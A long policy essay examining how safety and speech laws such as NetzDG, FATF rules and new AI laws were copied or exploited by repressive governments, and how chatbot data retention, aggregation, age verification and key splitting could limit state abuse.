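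Russia is the clearest case of direct copying. Less than two weeks after Germany's Bundestag adopted NetzDG, members of Vladimir Putin's party submitted a bill that cited it and set the same 24-hour deadline. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, notes that the Russian measure also used the same threshold of two million users (EFF, 2020).

Other governments cited Germany's NetzDG to justify their own laws more than they copied its text. Malaysia's communications minister defended a 2018 law against fake news by claiming that Germany had "its own anti-fake news law", although NetzDG does not ban false news as such. Within weeks, a Malaysian court had convicted a man over a video in which he claimed that police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said they took eight minutes. Malaysia later repealed the law.

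In 2017, the Venezuelan government's assembly passed a law against hatred, after a senior official had cited NetzDG. The law gave networks six hours to remove a post and punished promoting hatred with 10 to 20 years in prison. Mchangama and Fiss report that the authorities detained or imprisoned several people for online "hate", including journalists and teenagers. The prison terms did the most damage, and Venezuela added them itself, since NetzDG penalized companies and did not increase prison sentences.

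France also cited NetzDG, and its parliament passed a similar law, but the Constitutional Council struck down most of it in June 2020, before it could take effect. The council objected that companies would have to decide whether posts were illegal without a judge's involvement, in too little time and under heavy penalties. Lewis (2023), in *The NetzDG and the Avia Law*, attributes the different outcomes in France and Germany partly to France's broader constitutional protection of speech.

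Mchangama and Fiss acknowledge that several of these governments already restricted speech harshly and might have tightened their laws anyway. The evidence supports a modest version of their argument. Germany's NetzDG gave other governments a law to copy and an answer to foreign critics, but it is hard to name anyone who went to prison and would have stayed free without it.

### Turkey's version

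Turkey's parliament passed its social media law on July 29, 2020, after a series of allegedly insulting tweets about President Erdoğan's daughter and son-in-law. A government spokesperson said, "we looked at Germany as our starting point for all of it", and many parts of the law match Germany's.

| | Germany, 2017 | Turkey, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | At least two million registered users | More than one million daily visits from Turkey |
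| Content | About 20 listed crimes | Violations of privacy and "personal rights", and listed crimes that include insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic |
| Deadline | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, otherwise generally seven days | 48 hours to answer a user's complaint |
| Who decides | The company or an independent review body, with a court ruling before a fine over particular posts | The company or a court |
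| Local representative | Required, with a fine for refusing | Required, with fines, an advertising ban and loss of up to 90% of bandwidth for refusing |
| User data | A contact person must answer police requests within 48 hours | Companies must keep Turkish users' data in Turkey |

Mondaq's *Amendment Law on Social Networks* lists Turkey's penalties for refusing to appoint a representative in order: fines, a ban on Turkish companies buying advertisements from the network, a bandwidth cut of up to half, and finally a cut of up to 90%, which would make most networks unusable. The last penalty has no German equivalent because, unlike a German fine, it also punishes everyone in Turkey who uses the network.

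Turkish courts can order a removal and must approve any cut in bandwidth, whereas in Germany a company could delete a post without involving a court. But single judges issued the Turkish orders, and appeals went to another judge of the same kind. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, had criticized this arrangement in 2017. Comparing the clauses of the two laws would not reveal this difference between the countries' courts. Kettemann described countries that adopt the German template this way as having "the law without the rule of law".

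At first, companies found a gap in the Turkish law, which punished them severely for refusing to appoint a representative but only mildly for refusing to remove content. ARTICLE 19 and Human Rights Watch say the companies appointed representatives while promising not to comply with every demand for removals or data. The duty to store data in Turkey had no explicit penalty, and IAPP's *Turkish data localization rules in effect for social media companies* reports that lawyers suspected the government had left the penalty out to have something to negotiate over.

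Turkey's parliament passed Law No. 7418 in October 2022, eight months before elections were due. According to EFF, companies must remove disinformation within four hours or face reduced bandwidth. ELIG Gürkaynak's *Law No. 7418 on Amendment of Press Law and Certain Laws* lists a fine of 3% of worldwide revenue for failures that include not storing data in Turkey and not giving the regulator information it requests. The law also made spreading false information a crime punishable by one to three years in prison. Analysts quoted in *Election disruptions loom as social media giants likely to resist Turkey's new law* (Spicer, Sezer and Kucukgocmen, 2022) expected companies to resist and their services to be disrupted before the vote.

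Twitter resisted only briefly. On the eve of the May 2023 election, it hid four accounts and about 400 tweets from users in Turkey, explaining that it had received what it understood to be a final threat to slow down the whole service. The new law set out this kind of threat, but the threat did not necessarily depend on it. Turkey had older powers to slow down or block websites, and had already blocked several hundred thousand of them by 2020.

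A journalist has also gone to jail under the disinformation clause. Sinan Aygül posted an allegation that police officers and soldiers had abused a girl, then withdrew it and apologized. Police arrested him in December 2022, and a court sentenced him to ten months. The post was wrong by his own account, but in most democracies a newspaper that made such a mistake would correct it, or perhaps pay damages.

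Turkey is still expanding its internet law. Moroglu Arseven's *New Rules for Social Networks and Game Platforms in Türkiye* describes amendments, effective in November 2026, that require age verification. According to CMS's *Türkiye amends Internet Law with new framework for digital game platforms*, game platforms now face the same penalties, which escalate from fines to reduced bandwidth. Protecting children is a reasonable aim, and other democracies have similar rules, but Turkey enforces its version with a penalty it created for companies that would not appoint someone to receive its demands.

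### How a standard-setter corrected its own rule

Germany could do little about the copies of its law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has much more influence over how governments apply its rules. It sends assessors to check compliance and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "gray list". In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that being listed reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. A finance minister who claims that a harsh law is necessary to satisfy the FATF can therefore sound convincing.

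In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) adopted what is now called Recommendation 8, a rule on charities and other non-profit organizations. It described them as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and told governments to review their laws. Some charities had funded terrorism, but the wording cast suspicion on every charity, from food banks to human rights groups, and some governments took advantage of it.

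In July 2020, Serbia's anti-money-laundering agency asked banks for the financial records of more than 50 organizations and people, including investigative journalists and human rights groups. In December 2020, a few weeks before a presidential election, Uganda's government had the bank accounts of several organizations frozen over alleged terrorist financing, including those of the country's main association of charities. It released the money after the vote. Also that month, Turkey passed a law whose title concerned the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but which also let the interior ministry suspend an association's officers if prosecutors charged them with terrorism offenses. Turkish prosecutors have often used such charges against journalists and lawyers.

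These cases are better evidence of repression than most of the NetzDG copies, because officials used the financial powers against identifiable critics. But they don't prove that Recommendation 8 caused the repression. The FATF never asked Serbia for a list of journalists, and governments can also use tax inspections and registration rules to harass charities.

In 2016 the FATF dropped its claim that non-profits are particularly vulnerable and told governments to concentrate on the organizations actually at risk. In 2021 it reviewed the unintended consequences of its standards and identified four main problems, including "undue targeting" of non-profits and violations of due process. It mostly blamed governments for misapplying the standard, which is fair for the years after 2016 but understates the role of the original wording.

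In November 2023 the FATF revised Recommendation 8 again. Measures now have to be "focused, proportionate and risk-based", and governments must avoid unduly disrupting charities' legitimate work. The accompanying guidance gives examples of bad practice, which a charity can cite if its government does what the FATF advises against. Assessors can criticize a country for regulating charities too heavily as well as too lightly.

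The correction took 22 years, and it will probably do little to stop governments that no longer need the FATF's standards as an excuse to suppress non-profits. In June 2022 the FATF expressed concern that Nicaragua was misapplying its standards for this purpose. It took Nicaragua off the gray list that October anyway, by which time the government had closed well over a thousand organizations.

### Borrowed rules in new AI laws

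Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 1, 2026, borrows much of the structure of the EU's AI Act. It sorts systems by risk, distinguishes a system's provider from its deployer, and requires technical documents and activity logs for high-risk systems. It also requires companies to report serious incidents, which can include harm to public order as well as to life, health and property.

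The EU's definition of a serious incident does not include public order. If a chatbot helped thousands of people find a banned protest, that alone would not be a serious incident in the EU, but Vietnam's authorities could treat it as one. Vietnam's AI law did not have to give the police new access to company records, because the country's cybersecurity law already lets them demand user information.

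Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026 and also resembles the EU's. It classifies systems by risk, requires labels on AI-made content, and restricts manipulation, social scoring (rating people by their behavior) and emotion recognition. People in Kazakhstan have good reason to want several of these practices restricted. But a ban on surveillance protects people only if someone can enforce it against the police, and Kazakhstan's courts rarely rule against the government in political cases.

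There is no public evidence so far that either government has used its AI law to punish a critic. This is only weak reassurance, because both laws are less than a year old and cases could easily stay secret.

The influence of Chinese provisions is harder to trace, because governments seldom cite China as a model for free societies. India's rules on AI-made content, in force since February 2026, resemble China's labeling measures in several ways. Large platforms must ask users to declare such content, and tools that create it must add a visible label and, where feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. India has neither confirmed nor denied the resemblance. Both countries were responding to the spread of deepfakes, so, as with NetzDG, similar clauses do not prove copying. The identifier could help police trace a person whether or not India copied the requirement.

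Democracies also copy safety laws. According to CCIA (2026), a lobby group for American technology companies, South Korea's amended Network Act explicitly draws on the EU's Digital Services Act but adds its own punitive measures. CCIA's members would have to pay for any violations, so it has a reason to make the act sound dangerous. Members of the US House Judiciary Committee also raised concerns about free speech in August 2026. According to MLex's *South Korea's Network Act aims to curb digital harms, protect users* (2026), South Korea's regulator replied that the act addresses social harms and protects users. Koreans who think the act goes too far can challenge it in the Constitutional Court, which has struck down online speech rules before.

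### The UN cybercrime convention

A treaty can spread a rule faster than copying, because every country that joins must write it into its own law. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, five years after Russia led the push to start negotiations. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and takes effect after 40 countries ratify it.

The convention covers ordinary computer crimes, such as hacking and online fraud, and the sexual abuse of children. But members must let their authorities order companies to preserve and hand over electronic data about any crime, even one that did not involve a computer. They must also help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

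Each country decides which crimes meet that threshold. In Vietnam, propaganda against the state carries five to 12 years, so it counts as a serious crime. Turkey's crime of spreading false information normally carries up to three years, which is too short, but the maximum rises to four and a half years if the author hides their identity. A Turkish request for help identifying an anonymous author could therefore qualify, while a request about someone who posted under their own name would not.

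The convention does not permit the suppression of human rights, and a majority of countries voted down Iran's attempt to delete that clause. A country can refuse to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, or if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law. A German or Canadian official could use these grounds to refuse, but the convention doesn't require refusal, so they don't protect a dissident whose data is in a country that is willing to help. The convention leaves judicial review of the new powers largely to each country's own law.

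No known case of repression has resulted from the convention, so the danger is still a prediction, but national cybercrime laws give some reason to take it seriously. Nigeria's 2015 act made it a crime to send messages the sender knows are false in order to cause "annoyance" or "insult", and police repeatedly used it to arrest journalists. Parliament narrowed the wording in 2024, after a West African regional court ruled against it, but police have continued to arrest journalists under the act.

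## What the evidence says about institutions, design and added harm

The continued arrests in Nigeria suggest that the people who enforce a rule can matter more than its wording. If this is generally true, where a safety requirement applies matters more than how carefully it is designed. Most of this research concerns cameras and police software, so applying it to chatbot logs or identity checks takes some guesswork.

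### Four positions

One view is that institutions decide the outcome and the tool matters little. Matthias Kettemann took roughly this view of the countries that copied Germany's social media law, and Cisco's defense that it sold China the same equipment as everyone else relies on the same idea. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report funded by the Human Rights Foundation, leans the same way. It accepts that automated policing and welfare systems have harmed people in democracies, but it attributes most of that harm to neglect and considers the harm in China deliberate.

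Others think design determines the harm, because some features encourage abuse under any government. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) makes this case most fully. It argues that authoritarian practices result from choices by developers, administrators and users, and that a country's type of government doesn't fully explain them.

Some skeptics argue that a safety rule adds little harm where the state already has strong surveillance. They usually say this in reply to a specific warning, as in the debate over AI chips that report on their use. Ryan and colleagues accept a limited version of this argument for Chinese courts, where they describe the threats from AI as "of a greater degree, not type".

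Finally, a foreign safety rule might help a repressive government without giving it any new capability, because the government can cite the rule in answering its critics. Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss argued this about Germany's law.

These positions are partly compatible. Police who already read everyone's messages may have no use for a log, but their government could still cite it as a foreign example.

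### Six surveillance systems

Sania and colleagues chose six AI systems from countries with different kinds of government. They followed each through ten stages, from the original idea and the purchase to testing, oversight and current use. Their sources included technical audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and journalism, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. They looked for features that could support six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or arresting people before they have done anything.

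| System | Where | Some of what the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety license-plate cameras | United States | Officers must log a reason for each search but often enter something vague |
| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Police have wide discretion, and procedures vary between deployments |
| SlimmeCheck, a welfare-fraud detector | Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city ended it |
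| Lavender, which recommends military targets | Gaza | Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | It combines medical, location, utility and other data on Uyghurs |
| Sfera, which lets metro riders pay by face | Moscow | By 2022 it had reportedly led to the detention of 141 people over protests |

The American system is worrying because no single organization controls it. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police. Customers own the data their cameras collect, and some share it informally with officers, which has given federal agencies a way around state laws on license-plate data. Flock can't detect when a user abuses the system. A city council can cancel its own contract, but that leaves most of the network running.

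A crude rule can do enormous damage when police aren't allowed to ignore it, as in Xinjiang, where the state controls nearly everything. The cameras there use advanced image recognition, but fairly simple rules determine whom the police detain. Early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and Ryan and colleagues write that police had orders to follow the platform without question.

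The study gives good reason not to trust a system just because a democracy runs it. It is weaker evidence that design determines the outcome. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later research, so they can't tell how often a risky feature leads to harm. Several of the features they list, such as gaps in regulation and officers who ignore procedures, are also institutional failures. They found no clear pattern by type of government, but Bernard noticed a partial one in their results.

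Amsterdam's system is the most instructive of the six. The software was biased, but auditors tested it, the city published the results, and officials cited those results when they shut the software down. A police ministry that wanted to harass foreigners could have read the same results and kept using the software.

### Protests and police purchases in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on cause and effect, although its data end in 2020. It compares 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 onward with a database of almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

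Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases in the next three months rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Police might have bought more in places where they already expected trouble. To rule this out, the economists used thunder and heavy rain, which can affect whether people gather and which the police can't control. Purchases rose even more after unrest that the economists could trace to the weather, by roughly 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

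They then checked whether the purchases worked, by comparing how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in areas with different amounts of police AI. Their main estimate, with everything in standard deviations from the average, is approximately:

*effect of protest-prone weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × facial recognition the police already had*

The effect was 0.92 in an average area and 0.69, a quarter less, in an area with one standard deviation more police AI. Where police had also bought plenty of high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Facial recognition that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign that richer or more modern areas have fewer protests.

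Unlike the weather, the amount of AI was a choice, and areas that bought a lot of it may also have suppressed protest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested for some of these, including police hiring, and the result held. But they counted unrest from news reports, so police who became better at keeping protests out of the news could appear to have prevented them. The estimate is also fairly imprecise.

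Even with those doubts, the study is a serious problem for the claim that new tools add little where surveillance is already strong. China's police had formidable powers before they bought facial recognition, and the purchases still seem to have reduced protest. But the police chose this technology to reduce protest, and a chatbot log that a foreign regulator designed to catch hackers might be much less useful to them.

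The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first police contract after local unrest, a typical company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have. It became roughly three times as likely to start exporting.

### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists later found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

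China sold surveillance AI to democracies and autocracies in nearly equal numbers, while American sales went mostly to established democracies. To check that this didn't just reflect China's overall trade, the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced products. Relative to those products, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy. American exports had no such bias.

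Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Established democracies did not buy more in years of unrest.

Elections tended to become less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more of this technology during unrest, but not in established democracies that bought it. This fits the view that institutions matter most, since the technology was similar but the results differed by type of buyer. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought from the United States showed a similar decline, though the evidence for it is less certain. The seller's nationality may therefore matter less than what the buyer wants.

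None of this proves that the technology damaged the elections. A government that plans to rig a vote might buy cameras as part of the same plan, and these governments also imported more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Beraja and colleagues think the imports and the decline may both result from a move toward greater political control.

One of their comparisons is less striking than it sounds because it covers so few countries. Among the less democratic countries that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one of 21 became an established democracy, compared with five of 23 among those that bought less. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

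The figures also rely heavily on company announcements and news reports, so they miss secret sales, and they don't show what anyone did with the equipment.

### Comparing the same tool in two places

Governments choose their tools, which makes it hard to separate a tool's effect from the government's intentions. A police force that has decided to crush protest will buy software, hire informants and arrest organizers, so arrests will rise as it adopts the software even if the software is useless.

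Officials also hide abuse, and they can hide it better where reporters risk prison. A count of known abuses could therefore make a country with a free press look worse than one without.

A good comparison would keep the tool the same and vary the institutions. If a chatbot company operated in two countries with the same logs, retention period and policy on police referrals, researchers could count each government's demands, the company's disclosures, and the prosecutions for protected conduct that used those records. OpenAI doesn't break down its published totals by country, so outsiders can't start this comparison. Country-level figures would still understate the harm in the more repressive country, because frightened users would already have stopped typing anything risky.

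Ryan and colleagues did something like this on a small scale for censorship. They showed Chinese and American models about 200 images, many of them politically sensitive, such as photographs of the Tiananmen Square protests. They tested two of the Chinese models through providers in both the United States and Singapore. These two models refused more often through Singapore, so the service around a model seems to matter. But they also refused some requests through American providers, so part of the censorship was in the models themselves. The separation was imperfect because one Singapore provider also had servers in China and didn't disclose which ones it used.

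Flock's cameras offer another partial comparison, since American states use the same system under different laws. In 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records released later showed that officers had opened a death investigation over the fetus. A search like this undermines the comparison, because police can use data from one state to enforce another state's law. It also meant that the woman was only as protected as the weakest rules in the network allowed.

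Hong Kong comes closer to a before-and-after test. On June 30, 2020, China imposed a national security law on the city. The law lets the city's leader choose the judges who hear national security cases. Within days, Google, Facebook and Twitter paused processing data requests from the Hong Kong authorities. Google later disclosed that it had received 43 requests in the second half of 2020 and produced some data for three. It said one was an emergency involving a threat to life and the other two concerned human trafficking.

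The city's residents were using the same services as before, but the companies no longer trusted the legal system behind the requests for data. They could refuse the requests partly because they kept the data elsewhere, whereas a local telephone company could not refuse.

### Records that outlive a government

Afghanistan is a recent case of a harsher government inheriting its predecessor's records. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of databases that the previous government had built with foreign money. One was a payroll system for the army and police, which the United States had funded to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who didn't exist. MIT Technology Review reported that it held about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of elders who had vouched for the recruit.

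The payroll system was a sensible measure against corruption, but when the Taliban took power, it gave them a list of people they had been fighting. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled this and other systems and might already have used some of the data against suspected opponents. It is harder to show that they caught a particular person through the payroll records, because they also had informants and could search houses for documents.

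The best-known older case is the Dutch population registers. In the 1930s the Netherlands kept a card on every resident for ordinary administration, which included the person's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used these registers, along with a new compulsory registration of Jews, to find people for deportation. About three-quarters of the country's Jews were murdered, compared with about a quarter in France. Members of the Dutch resistance recognized the danger of the records and set fire to Amsterdam's registry in March 1943.

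The registers made the deportations easier, but they were not the only factor. The researcher Marnix Croes found that survival rates differed widely between Dutch municipalities, although all kept the same kind of records, and attributed part of the difference to how fiercely the local police hunted people in hiding.

Government access to personal data can also widen without a change of regime. For years the American tax agency encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns, which federal law keeps largely confidential. In August 2025 it gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 people. One federal judge had refused in May to block the agencies' data-sharing agreement, but another ruled in November that the transfer was probably unlawful.

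These cases are the best argument for taking design seriously even in countries with good institutions. A government can fall in a week, and the data its agencies and companies have stored remains. The new government can demand about a month of conversations from a company that keeps them for 30 days, but seven years of safety scores from a company that keeps those for seven years, as Anthropic does for flagged consumer chats. Some of those scores would date from a time when people had no reason to be careful.

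### How much harm a new record adds

The claim that a safety rule adds little harm depends on what the state can already do. A rough way to estimate the number of people it newly exposes is:

*newly exposed share of the population = share the new record covers × share of those records the state can obtain × share of those people it couldn't already monitor*

Suppose a chatbot log covers half of a country's people. These figures are invented:

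| Situation | Records obtained | People not already monitored | Newly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong surveillance, local company | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Weak surveillance, local company | 100% | 90% | 45% |
| Weak surveillance, foreign company that usually refuses | 1% | 90% | 0.45% |

The same log exposes nine times as many people in the country with weak surveillance as in the country with strong surveillance. But it exposes very few if a foreign company holds the only copy and usually refuses to hand it over. Requiring companies to store data locally would move the country from the last row to the one above it and expose a hundred times as many people.

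The calculation probably understates the danger in the first row because it treats people as either monitored or not. A state that reads someone's messages may still not know what they ask a chatbot about their faith or plans. Chatbot traffic is normally encrypted on its way to the company, so tapping the network wouldn't reveal the text.

Even China has gaps in its ability to monitor minority languages. Ryan and colleagues found that leading Chinese language models were poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because companies have little commercial reason to improve them. The government is therefore funding a laboratory at Minzu University of China, in Beijing, that is developing models in those four languages, partly to analyze public opinion. Companies also still advertise for human censors, including some who read Uyghur or Tibetan, partly because software misses satire and coded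 language. Even the Chinese state could gain a great deal if a foreign company built and published a very good Uyghur-language detector of violent threats.

Tools can also be more effective in combination. In the study of Chinese protests, cameras reduced unrest only when combined with facial recognition. A new log might add little until someone connects it to other records. Chinese officials are building such connections. In Shanghai, the 206 System platform links data from police, prosecutors and courts, and can assess how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that it drew on more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the system's recommendation but did not fully disclose the data and methods behind it.

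A separate Shanghai system checks prosecutors' decisions. If it recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and get approval. A chat log that reached a system like this could count against a person even if no official intended to punish that person for writing it.

Rules can also add capability by creating a market for it. China requires online companies to police their users, and small companies can't easily build the software, so Tencent and Baidu now sell it to them. The requirement has made censorship cheaper for everyone, including companies that might once have done it badly. The Strategist warns that companies in open societies could do something similar if they are guided only by profit. Demand for tools that detect dangerous users could lead them to do so, since much of the same software can detect dissidents.

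The argument from existing surveillance is therefore reasonable for a narrow record that mostly duplicates what a state already has, but weak for a record of private conversations, especially in a country whose police could not otherwise collect one. The countries that bought surveillance AI in years of unrest presumably thought they needed it. A safety rule that made companies monitor users for the government could give such a country some of the same capability without a purchase.

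### Legitimacy without capability

It is harder to measure whether a foreign safety rule makes repression more respectable. Governments cited Germany's social media law to answer critics, but those that cited it were about as likely to be unfree as those that passed similar laws without citing it. To establish that effect, a study would have to show that citing a foreign law brought a government milder criticism or let it pass a measure it would otherwise have dropped.

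Israel's military defended its Lavender system by pointing out that analysts check each target against international law and the military's own rules. If reporters' accounts of 20-second checks are accurate, this safeguard did more to justify the system than to limit it. A log of police searches or a company's human rights review could serve the same purpose if nobody enforced it.

China seems to need foreign rules to justify its own less than most countries do. It called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in 2017, and its rules for generative AI took effect before the EU adopted the AI Act. A set of test questions for its national safety standard classes a question about how to plan a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist values, a category that did not come from Western law. But because the standard also covers risks that foreign rules cover, such as terrorism, officials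 can more easily present its whole list of risks as ordinary AI safety.

Smaller governments that depend on foreign aid or investment probably benefit more from a justification borrowed from abroad, because foreign criticism can hurt them more. A respected model law could therefore matter to them even if it gave the police nothing new.

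## Designing requirements for places with weak safeguards

People who draft a model law have no control over the courts in countries that copy it, and a company with one worldwide policy will apply it in some countries where no judge restrains the police. Both should write for the place with the weakest safeguards that the rule is likely to reach. This mostly means changing what companies record, who holds the records and who can obtain them. Fair criminal laws and a remedy for people the state has wronged matter just as much, but drafters abroad can't provide them.

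### Keeping less and deleting sooner

In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information about two phone numbers from the maker of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One number had no account, and for the other the company could supply only the dates the user joined and last connected.

An AI company's chatbot has to read messages to answer them, and its safety staff need some history to spot an attack. But the company can keep that history short. If it deletes chats after a week instead of a year, a government that demands them gets about a fiftieth as much. It can also delete IP addresses after a day or two, much as New York's chatbot law requires companies to delete age data immediately.

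Deleting logs early protects what people wrote in the past, but it does little to protect what they write next, since a government can repeat its demand every week. It also reduces safety somewhat by making slow attacks harder to detect. If logs are kept for a week, an attacker who tries 300 variations of a prompt in one afternoon would still stand out, but one who tries a single variation each day would leave only seven in the logs.

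A common compromise is to delete ordinary chats quickly and keep flagged ones for longer. The flagged chats then need the most protection, because the police could use them as a list of suspects. A filter that flags only chats about weapons and planned violence produces a list that is of little use for finding critics, but one that also flags "extremism" may capture much of the political opposition.

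### Counting conversations instead of reading them

Some safety work doesn't require identifying individuals. A company can learn whether fraudsters have started using its chatbot to write fake job offers by counting such conversations, without knowing who wrote them. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. One model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final model checks the description for private information. *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool reconstructed the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups containing private data.

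In spring 2026, three outside research groups used the tool to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. They saw only categories and percentages, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). When the tool finds prohibited uses, Anthropic passes the totals to its safety staff. But mistakes are hard to catch, because a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category and nobody can read them to check.

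Clio's privacy protection is also weaker than it looks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a few facts about a person and could add chats to the system recovered that person's medical history from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. The share fell when the system analyzed more chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also reported that outside auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the audit did not rule out their attack. The attack could require a very large number of planted chats, which would deter most attackers but perhaps not an intelligence agency.

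*Urania* (2025) describes a system with a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

*chance of a given result with your chats ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without them*

The company chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. When ε is 0.1, including your chats can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The usual method is to add random error to the counts. If each person can add only one to a count, the published count will be off by about ten on average. An error of that size hardly matters for 20,000 attempted frauds, but if six people are trying to make a nerve agent, the published figure could easily be zero or 15. Private totals therefore work badly for the rare, catastrophic harms that worry AI companies most.

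Totals can help a repressive government too. A figure showing that conversations about strikes have doubled in one city identifies nobody, but police can use it to decide where to look. Police who can demand the conversations themselves don't need the totals. Using totals instead of individual chats protects users from the company's staff and outside researchers, but it protects them from the state only if the company deletes the chats after counting them.

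### Proving an age without giving a name

The most common age checks still require users to identify themselves or submit a picture of their face, according to KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from Georgetown University. The EU has designed an alternative that reveals to a website only that its visitor is over 18. France, Italy, Spain and four other countries are piloting it, according to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*.

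The user proves their age to an issuer, such as a bank, a phone company or a government register. The issuer then sends the user's phone a batch of digitally signed proofs that state only that the holder is over 18. The European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* recommend batches of 30 proofs and require the user to identify themselves again at least every three months.

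When a website asks for proof, the app shows the user which site is asking, and the user approves with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. The phone then sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the phone holds a validly signed credential without revealing the signature. The signature is hidden because each one is unique, so two websites that saw the same signature could tell that they had the same visitor.

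The website checks the calculation and confirms that the proof comes from an issuer on an EU list. It never contacts the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which site the person visited. Even police who had both the issuer's and the website's records could not use the age check to connect a name to an account.

Some phones can't do the calculation, so they send one of the signed proofs instead and then delete it. The European Commission's *Threat Model* acknowledges that if an issuer had secretly kept copies, or a government had compelled it to help, the issuer could match the copies with a website's records and identify the visitor. It rates this risk as low and accepts it "on the strength of governance controls", meaning mainly audits, data-protection law and national supervision. A country without those controls shouldn't use this fallback, although dropping it would exclude people with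 older phones. Member states can also adapt the rules on data retention, so a government that copied the design could tell issuers to keep everything.

EFF argued in August 2026 that issuers could track every use of a credential, and that authoritarian governments could pressure issuers to cut people off. AVPA, the trade association for companies that check ages, replied that these are faults of particular designs, not of the cryptography. AVPA is right about tracking, at least for the EU's design on paper, though EFF also reported that the zero-knowledge feature was not yet switched on for ordinary users. EFF has a point about cutting people off. Although an EU issuer normally can't cancel a proof it has sent, it could refuse to renew one, and the person would lose access within three months.

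Without a way to cancel proofs, someone who stole an issuer's signing key could forge proofs that worked for up to three months. But adding cancellation would create another privacy problem. *ShadowPath* (2026) explains that websites could link a person's visits if each cancellation check revealed the same entry on a list, and proposes that the phone do the lookup itself.

Similar credentials could show that a user is a real person, or the same person as last time. If each person had one permanent pseudonym per service, a company could keep out a banned user without learning their name. OpenAI failed to keep out a banned user before the Tumbler Ridge killings. *Clear Human Web* (2026) notes that anonymous tokens already exist but lack an issuer to vouch that the holder is a person. It proposes building on the digital identity wallets that every EU member state must offer for free.

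Whoever issues such credentials gains power over who can go online. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, warn that central issuers can exclude people and create new points of control. In February 2023, Nicaragua stripped more than 300 of its critics of their citizenship. If a chatbot had required a credential from the Nicaraguan state, those critics could have lost access to it. Even if a system hides people's names, a government can still decide that news about protests is unsuitable for children. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, count censorship among the main side effects of age checks.

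### Splitting the data and moving it abroad

A company that must keep some chats can encrypt them and split the key into three parts so that no single government can open them. It gives the parts to organizations in, say, Canada, Germany and Japan. Any two parts can rebuild the key, but one alone reveals nothing. Police who raid the German organization can't open the chats with its part, and if the Canadian organization goes bankrupt, the other two can still open them.

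The organizations that hold parts of the key have to be independent, because a parent company can order its subsidiaries to cooperate. Splitting the key also slows down honest police in an emergency, and it protects only stored chats, since the chatbot has to read new ones.

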